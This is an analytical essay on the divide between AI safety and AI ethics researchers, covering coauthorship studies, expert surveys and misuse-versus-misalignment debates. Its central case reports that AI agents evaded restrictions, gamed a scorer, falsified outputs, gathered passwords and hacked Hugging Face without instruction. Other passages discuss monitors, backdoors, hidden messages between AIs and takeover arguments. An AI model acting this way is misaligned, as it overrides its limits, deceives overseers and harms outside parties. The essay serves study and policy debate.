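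Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge support each other. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that stories about AI help determine which research governments fund and how journalists describe the technology.

This history makes the distraction argument more plausible because it shows how ideas could lead to money and jobs, but it does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. A donor who cared mainly about human extinction might have funded work on pandemics rather than fairer hiring software. The origin of a belief also does not show whether it is true. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend separating the general idea of AI safety from objectionable versions of it.

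### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authors is the most detailed evidence that safety and ethics researchers work separately, but its method creates some of the separation it reports. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and scored each author by their papers. Using these scores, they found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

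Two people who write a paper together both receive that paper's score, so co-authors tend to look alike even if they chose each other for reasons unrelated to their field. Someone whose papers use only safety terms can never have co-written a paper with someone whose papers use only ethics terms, because the joint paper would have to contain terms from at least one list, which would count for both of them. Every link between the groups must therefore involve an author who has used both kinds of term, as about half the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had. The headline figure depends heavily on how Roytburg and Miller divided these authors between the groups.

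They compared their results with a network in which they had randomly shuffled the labels among authors. This check is useful, but it doesn't remove the effect of shared papers.

Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields to 5 per cent of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Almost any two groups in this network would be linked mainly through the same few prolific people, so the result is weak evidence of a special rift between safety and ethics.

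They also measured how many pairs of researchers were connected by a chain of no more than five links:

| Pair of researchers | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One from each field | 16.9% |

Roytburg and Miller stress that 21.5 per cent of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher would have been connected if the labels had been random. But by this measure an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, and the safety researchers formed the tighter group.

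The study cannot show whether ethics researchers consider misuse the main risk. Its list of safety terms includes "AI misuse" and "AI weaponization", while its ethics list includes "predictive policing" and "facial recognition". An ethics researcher who wrote about the misuse of facial recognition could therefore count as mixed. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of opinion, since people often write with colleagues from their own department and may agree with researchers they have never met. Roytburg and Miller themselves think the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual.

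### Common ground

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023, they searched two academic databases for papers on AI containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading and screening them, they kept 383.

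They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as an AI resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. They put other research on misaligned goals under "lack of control enforcement", so the size of the smallest group understates the amount of work on misalignment.

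Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers with other concerns, misleads the public and leads people who doubt the existential risk to resist safety measures. Their review supports a broader use of the word "safety", but it is weaker evidence about alignment researchers. Searching for "robust" was bound to bring in many ordinary engineering papers. The review also left out most preprints and the online forums where alignment researchers discuss much of their work, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

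In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a definition of AI safety that includes any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under this definition, a study of biased hiring software would be safety research. They find the definition appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps are caricatures that hide disagreements within each field and leave out many people. They report that researchers on both sides want stronger regulation, doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously enough, and fear that design mistakes in today's systems will become harder to reverse. This account draws on published work and public debate, not a survey, so it can't show how many researchers hold each view.

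*Why They're Worried* (2023), which drew on interviews with people who signed the pause letter, found that a few of the expert signatories shared the letter's focus on existential risk, while many were far more preoccupied with present problems. One signatory, Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if no pause followed.

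## The points on which the communities disagree

The communities disagree about whether advanced AI systems will pursue their own aims, what counts as evidence, whom to trust with a system that obeys, and whether it helps to separate misuse from misalignment.

### Tools or agents

Some experts see AI as a tool that people will keep controlling, while others expect advanced systems to become agents with their own aims. Severin Field also found this division in a survey of AI experts. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face became another subject of dispute between the two sides.

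OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. The agents got around these restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face over several days, without any human telling them to.

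OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had started with impossible tasks. Within hours they had found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were produced.

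Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea of an AI acting on its own. He told KTVU in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that the system had followed instructions in its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at CSET, said in the same article that the system had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

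The goal of passing the test came from people, as Cools says, but instructions alone do not explain the agents' behaviour. Some wrote in their reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then went ahead, while others refused to take part. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected passwords and gained access that might help the group, which looks like a small case of instrumental convergence.

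The intrusion is weaker evidence for the full takeover argument, which requires systems that hide long-term aims from people. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did falsify some outputs in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts he and his colleagues examined, though every case they saw was a small, obvious test. The falsified outputs were meant to fool an automatic scorer, but the same technique could also mislead a human reader.

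Conditions at OpenAI were also unusual. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5 per cent. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The outside researchers had only six days at the company, and OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts.

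Philosophers have raised more general doubts about whether misaligned systems would seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an argument by Nathaniel Sharadin that extreme power may serve most goals no better than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that more resources always help with an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure", unlike a closed-ended one such as "have fun tonight". A second objection is that training may produce a collection of habits instead of a single aim. They answer that training could also reward habits of seeking power, but accept that systems with such habits or with closed-ended goals may be less dangerous.

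The July agents' behavior makes closed-ended goals look a little less reassuring. Passing one test is a limited goal, yet agents that were unsure whether the scorer would accept their answers spent days looking for more access.

Changing the training would be a good test. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced them. If agents stop behaving this way once training no longer rewards it, the intrusion will look more like an ordinary engineering fault. If they instead learn to do it only when nobody seems to be watching, alignment researchers will have a much stronger case. There should be other incidents to study, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies.

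### Misalignment, security breach or negligence

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the intrusion as a "security incident" and announced that it was working on it with Hugging Face. By 26 August it was calling the agents' behaviour misaligned, and it named four patterns: cheating, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also attributed the problem to the technology. Toner (2026) wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best of them still did not know how to prevent one.

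Security experts paid more attention to defence. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, as saying that organisations should ask whether they could spot an AI inside their network and shut it down quickly. Defenders can act on this advice without knowing why the agents attacked. Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compared the intrusion with the Morris Worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

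The communities disagreed about how new the problem was. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported that experts thought well-established security and policy measures could largely control AI systems capable of hacking. Security chiefs who met through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, thought conventional measures were still necessary but not enough against a system that would try any available path to its goal.

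Critics in AI ethics think both descriptions place too little blame on the company. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes her as saying she would have expected somebody to go to prison. DataEthics.eu called the inadequate test environment a human failure. Cools similarly said that switching off safeguards is "a human decision".

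OpenAI's own account considerably supports the charge of negligence. In late May, a team at the company had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

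The reactions did not divide neatly by community. Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, best known for its concern with existential risk, but he compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said that if he had committed criminal hacking, lawyers would have written his press release. Because journalists or social media made these comments prominent, they illustrate positions people in each field took but don't show how common those positions were.

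The three descriptions are also compatible. In Chaudhry's comparison, the spill requires both a corrosive chemical and a poor container, and the harm also depends on whether the neighbours could protect themselves. The critics differ over what should happen next. If the main cause was misalignment, OpenAI should change how it trains models; if it was weak defences, other companies need to improve their networks; and if it was negligence, somebody should hold OpenAI responsible. Misuse, in the usual sense, fits least well, because nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

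### Precedent and argument

The communities also disagree about evidence. Ethics researchers can count harms such as wrongful arrests and rejected job applications, and the US Commerce Department wants its AI centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. Alignment researchers reply that waiting for a precedent could leave it too late to act, because people may be unable to correct an AI system once it has taken control.

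Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask readers to imagine that superintelligent aliens with the power to destroy humanity are on their way to Earth. Even if every theory about the aliens' intentions were flawed, people would have good reason to worry. The comparison shows that ignorance about a powerful being is not reassuring, but it applies only if such a being is coming, which many critics doubt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their discussion as somewhat speculative and think that establishing the case would require extensive empirical evidence.

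People who judge risks by precedent will not always rank misuse above misalignment, because some forms of misuse have no precedent. Terrorists have used chemical weapons, but nobody has caused a pandemic with the help of AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which people with a language model and the internet produced biological attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of people with the internet alone. They also cite evidence from AI companies, published in 2025, that models were becoming more useful for such work. An official who acts on this trend relies on a forecast about future systems, as alignment researchers do.

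Several groups can claim that the Hugging Face intrusion proved them right. Toner wrote that AI developers had expected it, and Axios reported that security experts had warned for years that AI would one day carry out a complex cyberattack. Alignment researchers had predicted not only this capability but also that a system might use it without anybody asking.

How far the intrusion should change someone's mind depends on what else could explain it. Suppose that, before July, a person gave a 20 per cent chance to the view that ordinary training often produces systems with lasting aims of their own. If the intrusion was three times as likely on this view as on any other, the estimate should rise to about 43 per cent. If poor supervision of a model that had learned to cheat would have produced the same result whether or not the view was true, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. This helps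 to explain why Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people would face the implications, while Johnson's experts thought the danger manageable.

Both sides could make their views easier to test by predicting, for example, whether serious incidents will become rarer as companies add safeguards, or whether agents will become better at avoiding detection. Public records of incidents would then show whose predictions were closer, but would not fully settle what to do in the meantime. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a government acting on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. Someone who expects any damage to be reversible has much less reason to act early.

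### Whom to trust with a system that obeys

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that fully aligning an AI system would create a new danger. Such a system would try to do whatever its operators wanted, so if it were powerful enough to dominate humanity, they could use it to do so. An unaligned system would be much less useful to them because they could not rely on it to carry out a long plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human could safely be trusted with so much power.

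Guest and colleagues had earlier called a similar difficulty the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person or organisation a system is aligned with. If the principal is a totalitarian government, better alignment makes its surveillance system more useful and less likely to cause an accident that would hurt the government.

But they point out that the principal is often not the person who wants to misuse the system. When a customer asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the developer usually wants the chatbot to refuse, so better alignment with the developer reduces misuse. Alignment therefore helps against an ordinary customer, but it may make matters worse if the misuser runs the company, controls the government or has stolen the model.

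Current methods illustrate both effects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more common. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can retrain a model can use the same method to reward other behavior. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI research, the model named leading figures in the field and suggested assassinating them. In one sense, this version was more aligned with its user than the one OpenAI released.

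One reply to the argument about bad operators is that developers could align AI with everyone's interests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this answers the argument in principle, but think it offers limited protection in practice because whoever controls the model could retrain it to serve a smaller group.

Another possibility is a system that resists misuse. A dictator would find it hard to use an AI that was far more capable than people and firmly opposed to helping him. However, customers may not want an assistant that refuses them, and many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct it. A system that accepts corrections from its developers might also accept them from a dictator who had taken over the company that built it.

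The risks also depend on whether a system keeps its owner's present aims or follows the owner's aims as they change. A system that follows changing aims is more useful to someone carrying out a long and complicated plot. One that keeps the original aims is harder to redirect, but becomes misaligned if the owner's aims change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say it is unclear which kind current methods produce.

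Guest and colleagues also describe how partial success in alignment can increase danger even when nobody has bad intentions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would gain 10 from releasing a system and lose 100 in a disaster, while society would gain 20 and lose 10,000. At a 15 per cent risk of disaster, the developer expects to lose 15 and withholds the system. If better alignment cuts the risk to 5 per cent, the developer expects to lose only 5 and releases it. Society's expected loss is then 500, against a gain of 20. The release would benefit society only if the risk were below 0.2 per cent. Guest and colleagues call the range between society's threshold and the developer's, which is 10 per cent in this example, a "dangerous valley", and suggest that a licensing authority could stop releases in that range.

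None of these writers wants to abandon alignment work. Guest and colleagues expect institutions can reduce the problems enough to make it highly beneficial. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it could be worthwhile even if it always increased misuse, depending on how much it reduced the risk from misaligned systems. The robustness research they recommend would make a system's behaviour more stable without giving anyone finer control over its goals.

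Their claim about current methods is plausible but largely untested, since they reason from a few techniques and run no experiments. Researchers could test a model before and after alignment training with three simulated misusers: a customer, a thief with the model's files and a manager at the company. If the training helped the thief and the manager much more than it hindered the customer, the tradeoff would be serious. The result would still not show whether companies and governments deserve trust, the question on which many ethics researchers and security officials differ most.

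### Whether to drop the distinction

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo argues that people who misuse AI agents will increasingly do so by telling them to act on their own, and that after that instruction an agent may behave much as a misaligned one would. Hugging Face's experience gives this idea some support, since the company found, contained and disclosed the intrusion before it knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

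On the technical side, he argues that work against one danger often helps against the other:

- Developers monitor AI systems for bad behaviour and users for bad requests, with much of the same equipment.
- An AI that is waiting for a chance to pursue its own aims is hard to detect for the same reasons as an AI with a planted backdoor, since either may behave well until something sets it off.
- One AI might send another a hidden message that changes its behaviour. This resembles a "jailbreak", in which a human finds words that get round a model's safeguards.

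Ngo argues that, in governance, the categories of misuse and misalignment hide bigger differences between the people and places involved. He thinks that armed forces have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and that a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone else does. If so, open models could be useful for defence. Many people instead treat biological weapons as a problem of terrorists using open models, which is a reason to restrict such models. The danger from a misaligned system also depends on whether it runs on one obscure server or throughout a major army.

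Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. Most of the time, he says, people do not need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. He hopes this will keep the safety field from splitting between those who fear small groups with AI and those who fear large ones.

The best argument for keeping the distinction is that it helps people prevent harm before it begins. OpenAI is now training its agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. This may prevent another intrusion like the one in July, but it would not discourage a criminal who had trained a model to attack. A prison sentence may deter a criminal but not an AI. Courts also need to know what a person intended and what a company should have foreseen. Ngo's proposal is more convincing for detecting and stopping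 attacks already under way, when defenders may have no time to find out who is in charge.

His replacement also leaves out much of what ethics researchers study. A police force that lawfully uses a biased program to plan its patrols is not trying to seize power, so it is not a misaligned coalition. People may also disagree about whether a government that extends its powers is acting illegitimately.

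### Remedies that unite and divide

Some remedies work whichever danger is greater. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's examples include less competition between developers, outside risk assessments before release and clearer liability for harm. The table compares some common proposals.

| Remedy | Human attackers | Misaligned systems | Abuse or negligence by developers and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
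| Securing the files that contain a model | Keeps out thieves | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out | Does little, since they already have access |
| Incident reporting | Reveals new methods of attack | Reveals early failures | Exposes negligence, if the rules cover them |
| Outside audits | Test the safeguards | Look for unintended behaviour | Expose poor practice, if the auditors are independent |
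| Alignment training | Helps models refuse, though thieves can undo it | Is the main remedy | May provide a more obedient tool |
| Criminal penalties | Deter some people | Do not deter an AI | Work only if somebody enforces them |
| Releasing a model's files openly | Helps attackers and defenders | Helps outside researchers but makes the model hard to withdraw | Spreads power more widely |

Incident reporting and outside audits have the broadest appeal. After the July intrusion, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. Chaudhry asked for transparency and accountability. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

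People who agree on the need for audits may still disagree about who should set the terms. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, and they judged that its redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report noted. But OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its own investigation from their work. They also admitted that some of their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. An alignment researcher may gladly accept these limits in return for more than a thousand transcripts, but someone who wants to know whether the company was negligent needs access to the safeguards and the investigation that OpenAI excluded.

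Security for model files is popular with both alignment researchers and security analysts, but it offers less to anyone who mainly fears the company that owns the files. Guest and colleagues recommend securing model files and limiting access to large computing clusters, and they acknowledge that the limits on access could concentrate power.

Open release is the most divisive remedy in the table, and the intrusion gave its supporters a good example of how open models can help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to reconstruct the attack, leading Western models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia then launched an alliance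 to promote open models for cyber defence. Its members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good, but he rejected the claim that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Where attackers have a strong advantage, he thought openness was at least as likely to help them more. He wanted each model rigorously tested before release to determine whether it would raise the risk. Such tests could measure how much a model helps a hacker, but not how much power its owner would gain by keeping it closed.

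## What surveys across expert groups show

Much of the evidence so far comes from people who published their views or were quoted by journalists. A survey can show how common those views are if it covers the right people and both dangers. Two large surveys published in 2026 partly meet those conditions. In one, thousands of AI researchers said what worried them most, and in the other, a panel of specialists compared 24 risks. In both, more people picked a deliberate form of misuse than picked misalignment, though the panel gave the two fairly similar odds of causing a catastrophe. Neither survey gives separate results for officials, security analysts or ethics researchers, who make up most of the groups in the popular claim.

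### What worries AI researchers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) suspected that a few powerful people dominated the public debate about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* reports their survey of whether researchers in general shared those people's concerns. The team, based at University College London, had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The list contained 165,226 people who had written papers on AI and closely related subjects between January 2020 and February 2024.

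They emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The final results cover 4,260 people, of whom 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. The list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Alignment researchers may well have responded, but the survey did not identify them as a group.

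One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents could write whatever they liked, and 3,718 wrote something. O'Donovan's team sorted the answers by hand and gave each one up to three labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. These are some of the results:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
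| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

About 390 people mentioned malicious use and about 150 mentioned alignment or control. With so many answers, that gap is too large to be due to chance, although the response rate was only 7.6 per cent and those who replied may not be typical of AI researchers. Their worries varied widely. Malicious use was slightly ahead of the others, but almost nine in ten answers did not mention it.

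The sample answers for two of the labels don't fully fit their definitions. "Misuse" here means incorrect or inappropriate use, which could include an honest mistake by a doctor or a teacher. But its sample answer is about a powerful tool in "the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice. "Malicious use" means intentional harm by criminals or members of the public, but in its sample answer the blame also falls on armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations".

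The respondent who gave that answer added that they worried about how people would use much less intelligent systems for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue. This respondent publishes on AI, though people commonly attribute this opinion to policymakers and ethicists. When O’Donovan and colleagues asked where governments should spend money on AI research, respondents favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

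O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology, and they offer the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term dangers. The figure shows that few researchers consider extinction their main worry, but not that the others dismiss the possibility. A researcher who thought AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone could still write about unemployment because it seemed more likely.

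Another result from the same survey shows that these shares can understate how common a worry is. Only 4.5 per cent of answers mentioned bias and 3.8 per cent mentioned inequality, but when asked directly, a large majority of researchers agreed that they worried about AI harming some members of the public more than others. Concern about alignment and control may also be much wider than its 4.0 per cent share suggests.

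### Differences among the researchers

The risks respondents named varied somewhat with whether they thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Fifty-one per cent agreed that it was, and 24 per cent disagreed. Around 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Those who did not think it inevitable were more likely to name hype, at 10 per cent against 2 per cent of the others.

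This pattern fits the disagreement over whether AI will remain a tool or become an agent. Someone who doesn't expect AGI has little reason to fear that it will have the wrong aims. But the difference is small in absolute terms. About 95 per cent of the people who thought AGI inevitable named a main worry other than misalignment, so expecting very capable AI is not enough to make a researcher put misalignment first.

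Where people worked seems to have mattered less. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to name hype (7 per cent against 4) and jobs (9 per cent against 7), and hardly any named environmental damage. O’Donovan and colleagues report no comparable difference over malicious use or alignment. Bias was named by 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men, which suggests that people in the same profession can have different concerns depending on who is likely to be harmed.

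O'Donovan and colleagues took their list of possible harms from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, so the researchers' answers can be compared with the public's. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Disinformation and cybercrime are most obviously the work of propagandists and criminals, while the use of data without consent is a common complaint about AI companies.

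Researchers and the public differed much more over the benefits. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought that the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. People with more technical knowledge were more optimistic, but their view of the leading harms was no different. This fits poorly with the idea that people who understand the technology fear misalignment while everyone else fears misuse.

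The researchers answered in mid-2024, when an AI system attacking a company without instructions was still hypothetical. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two years later, so a new survey might find more concern about control.

### A panel that compared 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI risk specialists to estimate each danger separately. The study, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, so the experts could revise their answers over three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

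To qualify, participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's web page about the study, says the panel included policymakers from national governments, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers and people who manage AI risk for large companies.

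Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with each point standing for a 1 per cent chance of that outcome by September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy.

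The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no extra precautions against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no extra precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
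| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5 and 10% |

The fourth row is the study's category for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues report that precautions reduced the figure by 8 points to 9 per cent, so it must have been about 17 per cent before.

The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, the most dangerous kind of misuse, was about four points higher than the estimate for misalignment. That gap is small for this sort of study, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 per cent) includes the misalignment estimate. The two estimates also came from different, though overlapping, groups. On the panel, 84 people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment. If the first group were more pessimistic about everything, the gap could appear even if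 nobody thought misuse was the greater danger.

The risk at the top of the table, "dangerous capabilities", covers both misuse and misalignment. It means that AI systems acquire abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves, and under the definition the resulting harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. Saeri and colleagues explain that a harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon. They accept that the two categories overlap, since an AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could plausibly go under either. The 21.5 per cent therefore includes fear of misuse and fear of misalignment in unknown proportions.

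Experts estimated that precautions would reduce both dangers by similar proportions, from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and from about 17 to 9 per cent for misalignment, so they apparently saw both as partly preventable. But the study deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have pictured better security for model files while another pictured international inspections.

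### How misalignment fell out of the headlines

Saeri and colleagues picked out the five risks in the table other than misalignment for their average severity. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, published in July 2026, listed the same five but said that they stood out with higher probabilities. Misalignment was more likely to be catastrophic than false information, at about 17 per cent against 12.8 per cent, and slightly more likely than competitive dynamics.

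An average can hide a danger that will probably do little harm but might do a great deal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, which scores 3 on the five-point scale. Another has a 60 per cent chance of causing negligible harm (1) and a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (5). The second risk averages only 2.6, although only it could be catastrophic. False information scores high on average because it is already common and constantly does moderate harm. Misalignment scores lower because many people expect it to do either very little harm or an enormous amount.

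Axios also said that the probabilities would stay above 10 per cent even with precautions, but that is true of only three of the five risks it listed. Its opening sentence, about harm that "could kill millions", fits the study's threshold for deaths but not its financial threshold, under which a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

The financial threshold makes the study hard to compare with surveys of alignment researchers, who mostly have human extinction or permanent loss of control in mind. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The five-year limit also matters, because an alignment researcher who expected AI takeover to become a serious danger only in the late 2030s would have to give misalignment a low score, while terrorists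 and hackers who could misuse AI already exist.

### What the experts were most concerned about

In a separate question, every member of the panel could choose from the 24 risks up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of the experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, and dangerous capabilities each had 21.6 per cent. Misalignment was outside the top five, so at most 21.6 per cent chose it.

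If each expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 per cent of the panel. The most popular risk got about twice that share, and nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose it. The list also splits misuse into three items (weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, and fraud) but has only one for misalignment, AI pursuing its own goals. The share of experts who chose at least one kind of misuse could therefore be well above 26.8 per cent.

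Apart from misuse and misalignment, power centralisation is the best candidate in this survey for a danger that different communities might agree on. It ranked second on this question and third for likelihood of catastrophe. A few months later, leaders at the Summit on Existential Security also wanted more work on stopping humans from using AI to take over. However, the panel's definition covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentration of power, so someone who objected to the profits of large technology companies and someone who feared a military coup would have chosen the same item.

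The risks that most concerned the experts were not always the ones they rated most severe. Excessive reliance on AI systems ranked eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen familiar risks from outside their own expertise, or given weight to something the severity scale did not capture.

The panel's shares can't be compared directly with those from London, because the London respondents each had to think of a single worry themselves, while the panel members each chose three from a printed list. Power concentration got 3.9 per cent in London and 23.5 per cent on the panel, and much of that difference could come from the question format.

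### Disagreement about misalignment within the panel

Experts disagreed sharply, which the averages don't show. An average of 17 per cent could mean that everybody put the chance at 17 per cent, or that half put it at 2 per cent and half at 32 per cent. Saeri and colleagues say that experts differed most over the chance of the worst outcomes, and that misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were among the risks with more disagreement. Unlike cybercrime, none of these risks has a historical record from which to estimate a rate.

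The comments participants saw between rounds give some of the reasons. One expert did not think AI tools were yet advanced enough to create their own goals. According to an AI-generated summary for the panel, others argued that AI has no true goals, so any harm would come from human values built into a model. By contrast, some experts considered deceptive behaviour well demonstrated and pointed out that few organisations had adopted suitable controls. One complained that the field had "no unified theory" of how goals emerge.

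This is the argument about tools and agents again, now among people who all work on AI risk. Severin Field's survey of 111 experts found the same division and compared several professional groups. But its percentages and averages imply that only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers, so one person could change that group's result by more than 12 percentage points. The survey is therefore poor evidence about which professions hold which view.

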